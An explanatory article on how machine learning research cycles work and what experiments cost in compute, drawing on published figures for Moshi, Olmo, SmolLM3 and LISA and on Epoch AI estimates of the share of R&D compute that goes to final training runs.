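# How far AI can shorten its own research cycles, and what machine learning experiments cost

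## What a machine learning research cycle consists of

In machine learning, a program gets its abilities from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The program, called a model, contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. During training, the computer feeds the model text in short pieces called tokens, measures how badly the model predicts each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, called the loss. It repeats this step many thousands of times. People choose the model's internal design, the mixture of data, and numerical settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and much of machine learning research is a search for better choices.

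Each research cycle starts with an idea. The researcher writes the code for it and trains two small models, one with the change and one without. If the change helps, the researcher trains larger models to test whether the gain holds at scale. Changes that pass go into the final training run, which produces the released model. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how they worked, and their answers fitted a similar loop from hypothesis to experiment to result and back. Their accounts suggest that coding and debugging took more time than forming hypotheses.

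### From an idea to a final run

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had a single agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, try to improve an unusual design of image-recognition model. In each cycle, the agent read its research log, proposed one change, edited the code, wrote down what it expected, and submitted one training job. When the job finished, the agent compared the accuracy with the best so far and either kept the change or reverted it. For example, it raised the learning rate to 0.004, then reverted the change because accuracy fell from 93.96% to 93.41%. The agent repeated this cycle roughly a hundred times.

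About 90% of the project's ten weeks went to queueing or training. Searching the literature and reading the result each took seconds, and editing the code took under a minute. Training took anywhere from minutes to days, and waiting for a free machine on the shared cluster was often the longest step. The project had one agent working on one problem, and its designers let it run only one experiment at a time, so the 90% figure will not carry over to a company with its own machines. Still, coding, which filled the days of Owen's researchers, took the agent almost no time.

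Researchers make the first tests small because they need many of them. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. In its standard test, the team trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens. That is a third of the parameters and about 1/240 of the text, so each test needed roughly 1/700 of the arithmetic of the final run. For other tests, the team kept the full 3 billion parameters and cut the text to 100 billion tokens. When a change helped, the team added it to the baseline and tested the next change against the new version.

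Hugging Face concludes from this experience that researchers can confidently drop a change that hurts a small model, but must check that a gain holds with more training. *Navigating LLM Valley*, a 2026 review of optimizers (the rules that turn measured error into parameter adjustments), also warns that a method which improves a 100-million-parameter model may do nothing for one with 7 billion. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) found that the best newer optimizers trained models of 0.1 billion parameters 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, but models of 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes that this decline is inevitable. In its experiments, the advantage stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters,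 provided that the researchers correctly rescaled the learning rate and a second setting as the models grew. Some of the lost gain may therefore come from settings that no longer fit rather than from the optimizers themselves, and a researcher could not tell which from the small runs alone.

Large projects therefore test in stages, each with fewer but larger runs than the last. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments on how best to train an 8-billion-parameter model by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The researchers first tested individual design choices at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours (a unit explained below). They then combined the best choices and ran longer tests, at 16,000 GPU-hours, each removing one component from the combined recipe. The same approach works at hobby scale. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that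 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let a coding agent run 700 small experiments in two days. The agent found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

Researchers run tests before the final training run because a mistake in that run costs the most. Ted Moskovitz, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies scaling, told Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that his experiments are meant to reduce uncertainty before the company commits computing power to a big run. The tests can use more computing power than the final run. For the speech model Moshi, final training took less than 4% of all the computing, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026). The final run can still fail after this testing, and Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens because of a problem that had not appeared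 at smaller scale. A person or program therefore has to monitor the run. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks, gives run monitoring its own heading.

### Why theory rarely replaces the tests

Machine learning has few calculations like those an engineer uses to check whether a beam will hold before anyone makes it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede that practitioners found today's training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in their daily work. This concession carries some weight because the paper argues that a proper theory is on its way.

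The difficulty exists even though researchers know the update rule exactly and can record every parameter at every step of training. Simon and colleagues attribute it to complexity, because billions of parameters change together, each adjustment depends on all the others, and no one has managed to describe the data's structure simply.

Good intuitions about what will improve a model can fail. Hugging Face points to evidence that training on scientific papers from arXiv does not make models stronger and can even hurt small ones, although the papers are carefully written and dense with knowledge. This is probably because their style is so narrow. Intuitions about model design can fail too. Image models usually benefit from several attention "heads", parallel units that each relate parts of the input to one another. In an unusual design by Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, a single head did better,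 which the agent learned only by trying the alternative twice.

Theory already saves researchers some work. Scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, training data or computing power, help them decide how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text. Other results help them carry settings from small models to large ones. But scaling laws are curves fitted to earlier training runs, which also cost money.

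### The units

A *run* is one training of one model with fixed settings, whether it finishes or someone stops it early. Training Hugging Face's test model once on its 45 billion tokens is one run. A *sweep* is a set of runs that differ only in chosen settings, used to find the best values. *Which Geometry on Which Layer?* (2026), a study of optimizers, includes a sweep of 48 runs over learning rates for an image model. An *ablation* is a run, or a set of runs, that changes or removes one component to measure its effect. If a researcher removes one layer from a model, trains it again and accuracy falls by one point, the layer's estimated contribution is one point.

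The estimate could also be due to luck. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data, and a number called the *seed* fixes them. Repeating a run with new seeds shows how much the result varies by chance, but using several seeds multiplies the number of runs. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) used 2,160 runs to train 48 configurations on nine tasks with five seeds each.

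A *GPU-hour* is one graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI training, in use for one hour. *Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (2026), a study of ancient Chinese writing, used two such chips for about 18 hours per run, or 36 GPU-hours. The unit is convenient but depends on the chip, since a newer processor does more in its hour. A *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation, does not have that drawback, and total FLOP measures the size of a run. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the usual rule of thumb for language models:

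training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The model's prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Hugging Face's test run, which trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, therefore took about 6 × 1 billion × 45 billion, or 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

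*Wall-clock time* is the time between starting something and having its result. Dividing the FLOP a training run needs by the speed of the hardware gives the run's wall-clock time, a relation that EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* writes as compute = throughput × time. Chips never reach their rated speed in practice, so the estimate needs a utilization rate, which is the fraction of that speed they achieve. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* calculates that a model of 70 billion parameters that needs 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 44 days to train on 8,960 of Google's AI chips at 40% of their rated speed. Hugging Face's test run took a day and a half on eight GPUs, or roughly 300 GPU-hours.

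### Two sums

What a set of experiments costs in computing follows from a simple product:

compute cost = number of runs × cost of each run

When runs differ in size, one multiplies GPUs by hours for each run and adds up the results. The number of runs alone is a poor measure of the compute used. The 2,160 runs in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* took only 260 to 415 GPU-hours in total, because each lasted minutes. In *Which Geometry on Which Layer?*, a single seed of a 1-billion-parameter model took about 140 GPU-hours. That is about as much as the entire 48-run sweep, assuming each 2.8-hour run used one GPU. Published totals also tend to be too low, because researchers often don't record failed and exploratory runs. *Which Geometry on Which Layer?* states that its total excludes unlogged pilot runs.

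Time follows a different product:

wall-clock time = number of rounds that must follow one another × length of a round

A round is a group of runs that can happen at the same time. A run must wait for a later round if it depends on an earlier result or if there are not enough GPUs to start all the runs.

Suppose a team tunes three settings, trying five values of each. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, or 375 runs with three seeds per combination. If each run uses 8 GPUs for 8 hours, that is 64 GPU-hours per run and 24,000 for the whole sweep. A team with 80 GPUs can do ten runs at once, so it needs 38 rounds, or about 13 days. A team with 3,000 GPUs can do all 375 runs at once and finish in 8 hours, using the same number of GPU-hours.

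The team could also tune the settings one at a time. It would try five values of the first setting with three seeds each, then five values of the second using the best value found for the first, and then do the same for the third. That takes 45 runs and 2,880 GPU-hours, about an eighth as much compute. Each round needs the result of the one before, so the work takes at least 24 hours however many GPUs the team has. This method may also miss the best combination, because the best value of one setting often depends on the others. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent worked step by step like this throughout, so its hundred or so experiments took weeks, although a typical run lasted two and a half hours.

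### Where AI can save

Besides training, a round includes the time it takes to decide what to test, write the code and interpret the result. AI has already made a large difference to this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes carrying out an experiment as taking almost no human time, "even if it still has costs in compute". If the sweep above took a week to prepare and AI cut that to an hour, the round would shrink from 176 hours to 9. Even with instant preparation, the round would still last the 8 hours needed to run the sweep, and it would still use 24,000 GPU-hours.

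To lower that cost, AI must either do fewer runs or make each run cheaper. Doing fewer runs requires better judgement about which ideas to test, which researchers call research taste. One forecaster interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) separates this cluster of skills from those needed to carry out experiments. Another participant expected research taste to be harder to automate, since most ideas are mediocre and a few matter a great deal. Even with perfect judgement, AI would still need some runs, at least to confirm that a good idea works. Each run can be made cheaper with faster code, a smaller model or shorter training. But the speed of the chips limits how fast the code can run, and a model can become so small that its results no longer predict those of a large one.

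Researchers disagree about how much these savings could add up to. *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* asked five researchers at leading AI companies about an extreme case in which every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, for 900 times the mental labour. The interviews suggested that computing for experiments would still be a likely bottleneck, but that so much thought could get more out of each experiment. Computing came up as a limit eleven times in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, and others as a possible physical barrier to explosive growth. If the supply of GPUs is fixed, the total savings depend on how many GPU-hours it takes to find and confirm an improvement and how many rounds have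 to be run one after another.

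## How many experiments a project runs, and what they cost

Most papers on a new model give at most the cost of the final run and leave out the experiments before it. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, were among the first to report the cost of a whole project. They studied the logs of LISA, a 2018 model that analyses the grammar of a sentence and works out who did what to whom. In 172 days, its developers ran 123 small grid searches, which try every combination of a few settings, for a total of 4,789 jobs. The shortest job crashed after three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days.

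The jobs took 239,942 GPU-hours in total, equivalent to 58 GPUs running continuously for the whole period. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours, so the project used about 2,000 times the compute of a single training run. At 2019 cloud prices, one run cost between $52 and $175, and the whole project cost between $103,000 and $350,000.

The developers could do so many runs because each was small, averaging about 50 GPU-hours on chips much slower than today's. Nobody can repeat a million-GPU-hour run 2,000 times, and the projects that have published their costs since then have much lower ratios.

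### How much goes to the final run

The most detailed recent record comes from Kyutai, a privately funded lab that built Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. For *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, Kyutai gave outside researchers its logs of 3,534 runs over nine months and the total compute for a text model on which Moshi is based. All of this took 3.26 million GPU-hours. Designing the model and tuning its settings took 71% of that, ablations and safety analyses 11%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and the final runs less than 4%.

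Kyutai ran most of the ablations after it had trained the final model, to support the claims in its paper and prepare the release. Most of that 11% therefore did not improve Moshi itself, and a company that keeps its methods secret could skip some of it.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models in full, has reported how much computing it used for two generations of its Olmo language models. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters. The institute did 813 development runs for them, which used 680,000 of the total 1.65 million GPU-hours. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) covers Olmo 3, which has 7 or 32 billion parameters and comes in one version that follows instructions and another that reasons at length before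 answering. Development took 6.85 million of the total 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82%.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* compares this 82% with a development share of about 50% in the 2025 paper, but the comparison is mistaken because the 2025 paper's abstract puts development at about 50% of *training*, not of the total. The detailed figures confirm this. Development used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity, which is half of the 913 used by the final runs and a third of the total. In GPU-hours, development's share of the total was 41%. The energy share is a little low because the 913 megawatt-hours include about 84 for six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those as experiments raises the energy share to 40%.

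Development rose from 41% to 82% of GPU-hours between the two generations. That is an increase from 0.7 to 4.6 times the GPU-hours of the final runs, steeper than the increase in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*.

Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, but its experiments used less compute than the main training run. It reports that the main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, while ablations and debugging took 161,280. These figures are approximate. Hugging Face's table lists 15 days of ablations for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, but the accompanying text says 20, which would add 23,040 GPU-hours. The table also lists 30 days for the main run, including downtime, whereas *SmolLM3* (2025), Hugging Face's announcement of the model, gives 24.

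| Project | Runs | Total GPU-hours | Share of final runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 4,789 | 239,942 | 0.05% | Strubell and colleagues |
| Olmo models up to 13 billion parameters | 813, without final runs | 1.65 million | 59% | Morrison and colleagues (2025) |
| SmolLM3, without post-training | over 100 ablations | 437,760 | 63% | Hugging Face |
| Moshi | 3,534, without the text model's | 3.26 million | under 4% | *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* |
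| Olmo 3 | not published | 8.34 million | 18% | Morrison and colleagues (2026) |

### Why the shares differ

How much compute a project uses relative to its final run depends partly on how new the model is. Kyutai built a familiar kind of model, for text, and a new kind, for speech, within one project, which allows a fairly clean comparison. The text model's final run took 15.5% of all the compute Kyutai spent on that model, so the total was about 6.5 times the compute of the final run (1 / 0.155). For the main speech model, the total was about 40 times the compute of the final runs.

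*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* attributes this gap to novelty. Many groups had trained text models before, so Kyutai could start from a known design and mostly had to search for good settings. Researchers also have scaling laws for text models, so they can do more of their testing on small ones. Speech-to-speech models had far less research behind them, so Kyutai first had to find out what kind of design would work, and early experiments of this sort took 25% of the project's compute. It also had to do more of its testing at full scale. The final pretraining run of the speech model took only 3.9% of the compute for that stage, so the whole stage used about 26 times as much compute as the final run.

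Another part of the Moshi project suggests how much of this cost went into learning how to build the model. Kyutai built a speech generator to produce artificial conversations for training Moshi. The generator was a variant of the main model with slightly different late training stages. For post-training, which here taught the model to take turns in a conversation, the total cost was about 110 times the cost of the final run for the main model and about nine times for the generator. The lab, the chips and most of the design were the same, so the difference probably comes mainly from what Kyutai had already learned. Some of the difference may come from how Kyutai logged its experiments, since those logged under the main model would have helped with both.

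The main model took 60% of the project's compute, or nearly 2 million GPU-hours, which was 40 times the compute of its final runs. Even with years of published research to draw on, the text model still took 6.5 times the compute of its final run. If Kyutai had known as much about speech models and the main model had also needed only 6.5 times, it would have taken about 320,000 GPU-hours by a rough calculation, halving the compute for the whole project.

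Olmo 3 is a text model and yet had a high development share. Its training had several stages after pretraining. In mid-training, the model learns from a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates example answers, and in preference optimization it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, one group of GPUs generates answers and another updates the model to make the rewarded answers more likely. Morrison and colleagues (2026) give the cost of each stage:

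| Stage of Olmo 3 | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimization | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 503,049 | 35,605 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 909,581 | 79,537 | 91.3% |

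Their explanation is that every stage has its own settings, data and design choices to test. A project that only does pretraining goes through one major development cycle, whereas Olmo 3 went through at least six. A stage's development share also depends on the size of its final runs. Pretraining experiments took 2.8 million GPU-hours, but this was only about twice as much as the final runs because those were so large. The final runs for preference optimization took only 1,947 GPU-hours, and the institute used 34 times as many on experiments, for a development share of 97%. In mid-training, it tried many data mixtures and orderings, using 39 times as much compute as the final runs.

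The extra stages explain only part of the increase since the previous generation. Even in pretraining alone, development took 68.5% of the compute, compared with 41% for all of the earlier models. These percentages are a poor guide to where the GPU-hours went. Preference optimization had one of the highest development shares but accounted for only about 1% of all development compute. Pretraining had the lowest share but accounted for 41% of development compute, and mid-training accounted for another 35%.

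SmolLM3's experiments used little compute relative to its final run, partly because Hugging Face started from a published design and its own recipe for the previous model, SmolLM2. It also trained a small model on an unusually large amount of text, so a test of the full model on 100 billion tokens used less than 1% of the final run's 11.2 trillion. SmolLM3's figures also leave out post-training, where Olmo 3's development shares were above 90%.

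### A few runs use most of the compute

Even within one project, experiments vary widely in size. Leaving out the text model, the 13% of Moshi's runs that took more than a GPU-month each (about 730 GPU-hours) used 89% of the compute. Nineteen runs, or 0.5%, took more than three GPU-years each and together used 30% of the compute. Another 42% of the runs took less than a GPU-day each and together used a negligible amount of compute. According to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, Kyutai started the project with many short runs on a few GPUs, and a few large runs, especially long pretraining runs, used most of the compute.

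The average size of a run is still useful for planning a budget, and it was similar across three of the projects. Runs averaged about 790 GPU-hours for Moshi without the text model, 840 for the development runs of the earlier Olmo models, and at most 1,150 for SmolLM3's ablations. All three projects used Nvidia H100s. A run of that size takes four to six days on an eight-GPU server.

Because a small share of runs uses most of the compute, doing fewer experiments does not necessarily save much. If Kyutai had skipped every Moshi run that took less than a GPU-month, it would have done 87% fewer runs but saved only about 11% of the compute. It might even have been worse off, since small runs help researchers decide which large ones are worth doing. To save a large share of the compute, an AI researcher would have to avoid some large runs or make them smaller.

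Some of the large runs confirm what a team already believes. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face tested five ratios of two collections of English web pages, one richer in educational material and the other better for common-sense reasoning. Each test trained the full model on 100 billion tokens. Based on the speed of the main run, each took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and all five took about 10,000. Ratios of 50/50 and 60/40 did best, as they had for SmolLM2. The tests were still reasonable, because a poor mixture would have affected a main run of more than 200,000 GPU-hours. But a researcher with perfect intuition about data would have picked the same ratio without them.

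Ordinary research papers can involve as many runs as these projects at a tiny fraction of the cost. Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, connected two small language models so that they could exchange internal signals instead of text. One model had a calculator and the other had to answer arithmetic questions. To find out which layers to connect, the researchers tried 889 configurations, then repeated the chosen one with five seeds. Of the configurations they tried, 95.5% did better at arithmetic than the unaided model, so the choice of layers was evidently not critical.

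The 48 configurations in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* were every combination of four layer counts, four attention head counts and three counts of another component. All 2,160 runs together took less compute than one average Moshi run. Other papers need far fewer runs. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) studied how further training can make models stop writing out their reasoning. They used a sweep to choose a learning rate, then compared several training methods on four models with two seeds each.

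### Failed runs and debugging

Kyutai discarded 1,472 of its 3,534 logged runs, or 42%, because of bugs, mistaken configurations or badly chosen settings. It cancelled most of them quickly, so they used only about 10% of the compute, and just four took more than a GPU-year. By contrast, 13 of the 80 ablations took more than a GPU-year, and the average ablation used roughly 20 times as much compute as the average discarded run. Debugging runs, which check that the code works, used another 3.9% of the compute, about as much as all the final runs.

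By these figures, an AI agent that never wrote a bug and never chose a hopeless setting would have saved Kyutai at most 14% of its compute. A real agent would have saved less, because some settings look hopeless only after someone has tried them. The saving in staff time could have been much larger, since someone had to set up and check each of those 1,472 runs.

At Hugging Face, debugging and a failed start took a similar share, about 11% of SmolLM3's compute. Most of the problems appeared after the team launched the main run. Within hours, training speed fell sharply because the shared storage system could not hold all 24 terabytes of training data and kept removing files that the run still needed. The team copied the data to each machine, but the speed still dropped at intervals because the program that fed data to the GPUs built an index that grew with the planned length of the run. In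 the short test runs, the index had been too small to cause trouble.

After fixing these problems, the team trained without incident for two days and about a trillion tokens. The loss was falling as expected, but on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, SmolLM3 scored worse than the smaller SmolLM2 had at the same point in its training. The team had already tested every change to the design and the data, so it suspected one of the few remaining differences: the software split each layer of SmolLM3 across two GPUs because the model was too large for one.

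To check, the team trained a smaller model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. The software had used the same random seed on both GPUs, so the two halves of each layer started with related values instead of independent ones. The team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor results, then restarted the run from the beginning. The earlier 3-billion-parameter tests had used the same split and had the same bug, but they had looked normal, probably because the team was comparing them only with one another.

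Hugging Face caught the bug only because it tested the model during training and had kept old results to compare with. Validation and evaluation during training took 10% of the Moshi project's compute, not counting the text model, and *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* suggests doing them less often and on less data. That would save compute in most runs. But for SmolLM3, a few more days without a check would have wasted more compute than fewer checks would have saved, because each day of faulty training on 384 GPUs used 9,216 GPU-hours.

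### What the logs leave out

None of these totals is complete. The Moshi figures exclude data collection and processing. The 8.34 million GPU-hours for Olmo 3 exclude another 4.9 million that the institute used to generate artificial training data. Morrison and colleagues (2026) report these separately because that work used a different type of chip. Including them would lower the final runs' share from 18% to about 11%.

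Projects also benefit from earlier work. Hugging Face did not count the experiments behind SmolLM2 toward the cost of SmolLM3, although it reused their results. Kyutai developed Moshi from scratch soon after the lab was founded, so its logs include more early exploration than an established lab's would. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* gives this as one reason why Moshi's final run took an unusually small share of the project's compute. The paper contrasts Moshi with BLOOM, an older open language model whose final run took 31% of the compute, but that figure covers only work on the cluster that trained the final model.

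GPU-hours are also an imperfect measure of how much computing the experiments did. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, for example, the GPUs that updated the model stood idle about 75% of the time. Morrison and colleagues (2026) note that research runs generally use chips less efficiently than final runs. If so, development has a smaller share of the FLOP than of the GPU-hours, although they conclude that the gap between development and final training would be even larger in FLOP.

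It is hard to tell how well these projects represent the leading AI companies. The companies' final runs are far larger, which by itself would raise the final share. But they also pursue many ideas at once, including some that never lead to a release, which adds to their total. An estimate from financial disclosures, which Morrison and colleagues (2026) cite in support of their own result, puts final runs at 10–23% of R&D compute spending at three major companies. Olmo 3's 18% falls within that range, but this is only weak evidence that the project resembles those companies, because the estimate covers the spending of whole companies while Olmo 3's figure covers the GPU-hours of a single family of models.

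## How the cost of sweeps and experiment budgets has grown

Papers on scaling laws give a partial record of how experiments have grown, because each is based on many training runs. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, to find how best to split a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. They used the result to train the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Neither paper gives a total in GPU-hours, and DeepMind used Google's own chips instead of GPUs.

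### Larger sweeps since 2025

In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for a formula for setting the learning rate and the batch size, which is the amount of text a model reads between adjustments. They trained 3,700 models from scratch, using nearly a million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Each run took about 270 GPU-hours on average.

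The basic grid in this search had eight learning rates and eight batch sizes, so each combination of model size and amount of text needed 64 runs, and 18 such combinations needed 1,152. Li and colleagues also varied the data and the design of the models. Their largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) had 1 billion parameters, and they trained 120 versions of it on 100 billion tokens each. By the usual rule of thumb, each version took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 420 GPU-hours if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. At that rate, tuning two settings of this one small model took about 50,000 GPU-hours.

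The sweep produced these formulas, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

batch size = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

For the 1-billion-parameter model, the predicted learning rate is about 0.0016 and the predicted batch size is about 1.1 million tokens. In tests, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the best found by an exhaustive search.

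The same project used these formulas in its next study, the second part of *Predictable Scale* (2025), which presents a scaling law called Farseer. The researchers calculated reasonable settings for each model instead of searching a grid. They accepted that these settings might not be the best, since the loss changes little near the optimum. They trained about 1,000 models in roughly 3 million H100 GPU-hours. The study had about a quarter as many runs as the first, but each run took 11 times as many GPU-hours on average.

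The reinforcement learning experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for a single run of an 8-billion-parameter model and 50,000 for a run of a larger model. The researchers fitted a curve to the first half of the 100,000-hour run and found that it predicted the second half well, which they could not have checked with short runs. The other 250,000 GPU-hours would have been enough for about 70 of the study's smallest full tests or 16 of its longer ones. The study therefore probably had tens of full tests, whereas the first *Predictable Scale* study had thousands of runs.

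These sweeps have grown sometimes through more runs and sometimes through bigger ones, depending on the question. Between Chinchilla and the first *Predictable Scale* study, the number of runs rose about ninefold, while the largest dense model shrank from 16 billion parameters to 1 billion. A search over settings needs many runs but can use small models. Farseer and the reinforcement learning study examined how performance changes with scale, so they needed fewer runs and more compute for each.

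*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. But half of the 36 could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

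Even the largest of these sweeps use little compute compared with what a leading company has. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, put the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 57 million GPU-hours on A100s. The next generation of chip, the H100, is rated about three times as fast, so the same run would take roughly 18 million H100-hours, or six times the compute of the Farseer study. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half of it for R&D. That half could supply the Farseer study's 3 million GPU-hours in about three and a half hours.

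### How Epoch AI estimates the share of final runs

Companies' own budgets are harder to study because few companies publish them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that final runs account for 10–23% of R&D compute spending. It compares what three companies spent on R&D compute with what the final runs of their released models probably cost.

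The first step is to find the R&D spending. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, disclosed theirs when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI had not disclosed its spending, so Epoch AI used press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute "amortized" over multiple years, meaning that the $1 billion was one year's portion of a larger cost. Epoch AI assumed that the cost was spread over two years, which makes it $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If it was spread over four years, the total would be $7 billion, and the final runs' share would fall from 9.6% to about 7%.

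The second step is to match the spending to the models it paid for. A company pays for training months before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu assumed a lag of one quarter. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released from January to December 2025.

The third step turns the training FLOP of those models into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (rated FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

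The part before the price is the number of GPU-hours, because there are 3,600 seconds in an hour. Take a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s, which have a rated speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilization, it needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 each. Adding up the costs of all the final runs and dividing by R&D spending gives these shares:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Final runs, calculated from the share | Share of final runs |
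|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

### How uncertain the shares are

All three shares have wide error bars. For most training, Denain and Wu assumed utilization of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Across those ranges, the run of 10²⁴ FLOP could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. To see how these uncertainties combine, they calculated the total 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. In each calculation, they used the same utilization and price for every model because they assumed that both depend mainly on the market and the period. An error in either therefore affects all the models in the same direction and doesn't average out.

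Their article gives two ranges for utilization during reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoint of the first range (10%) is about three times that of the second (about 3%), so the estimated cost of that stage could differ by about a factor of three.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax did not disclose enough to calculate its training compute, so Denain and Wu estimated a cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. If the other models' costs stay at their median, MiniMax's share would range from about 16% to 48% depending on Hailuo 02's cost. Without the Hailuo models, the share has a median of 12.2% and a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the remaining models' share, because the R&D total includes whatever MiniMax spent on experiments for Hailuo.

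OpenAI's share also depends mainly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI based its estimate for that model on the number of chips and the length of the run, because it had better evidence for these than for FLOP. It estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges, again on a logarithmic scale, gives about 185 million GPU-hours and $390 million, or about four-fifths of the estimated cost of all OpenAI's final runs. The spending figures are also uncertain, because the investor documents dated from September 2024 and included a projection for the last quarter.

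The shares are also measured in dollars. A dollar spent on experiments probably buys less arithmetic than a dollar spent on final training, because research runs use chips less efficiently. If final runs reached 35% utilization and everything else reached 20%, final runs that took 10% of the spending would do 16% of the arithmetic.

Experiments took only part of the rest of the money, which also paid for generating synthetic training data and for training models that the companies never released. Olmo 3's logs list data generation separately, and it took more than half as many GPU-hours as all the development and training together. If OpenAI's proportions were similar, experiments would have taken much less than 90% of its R&D compute, but still several times as much as the final runs.

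Despite these uncertainties, final runs very likely account for less than half of spending at OpenAI and Z.ai, and probably do at MiniMax. The evidence is too weak to rank the three companies or to give a typical figure for the industry.

### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

R&D budgets have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. This growth did not come from larger final runs, since GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

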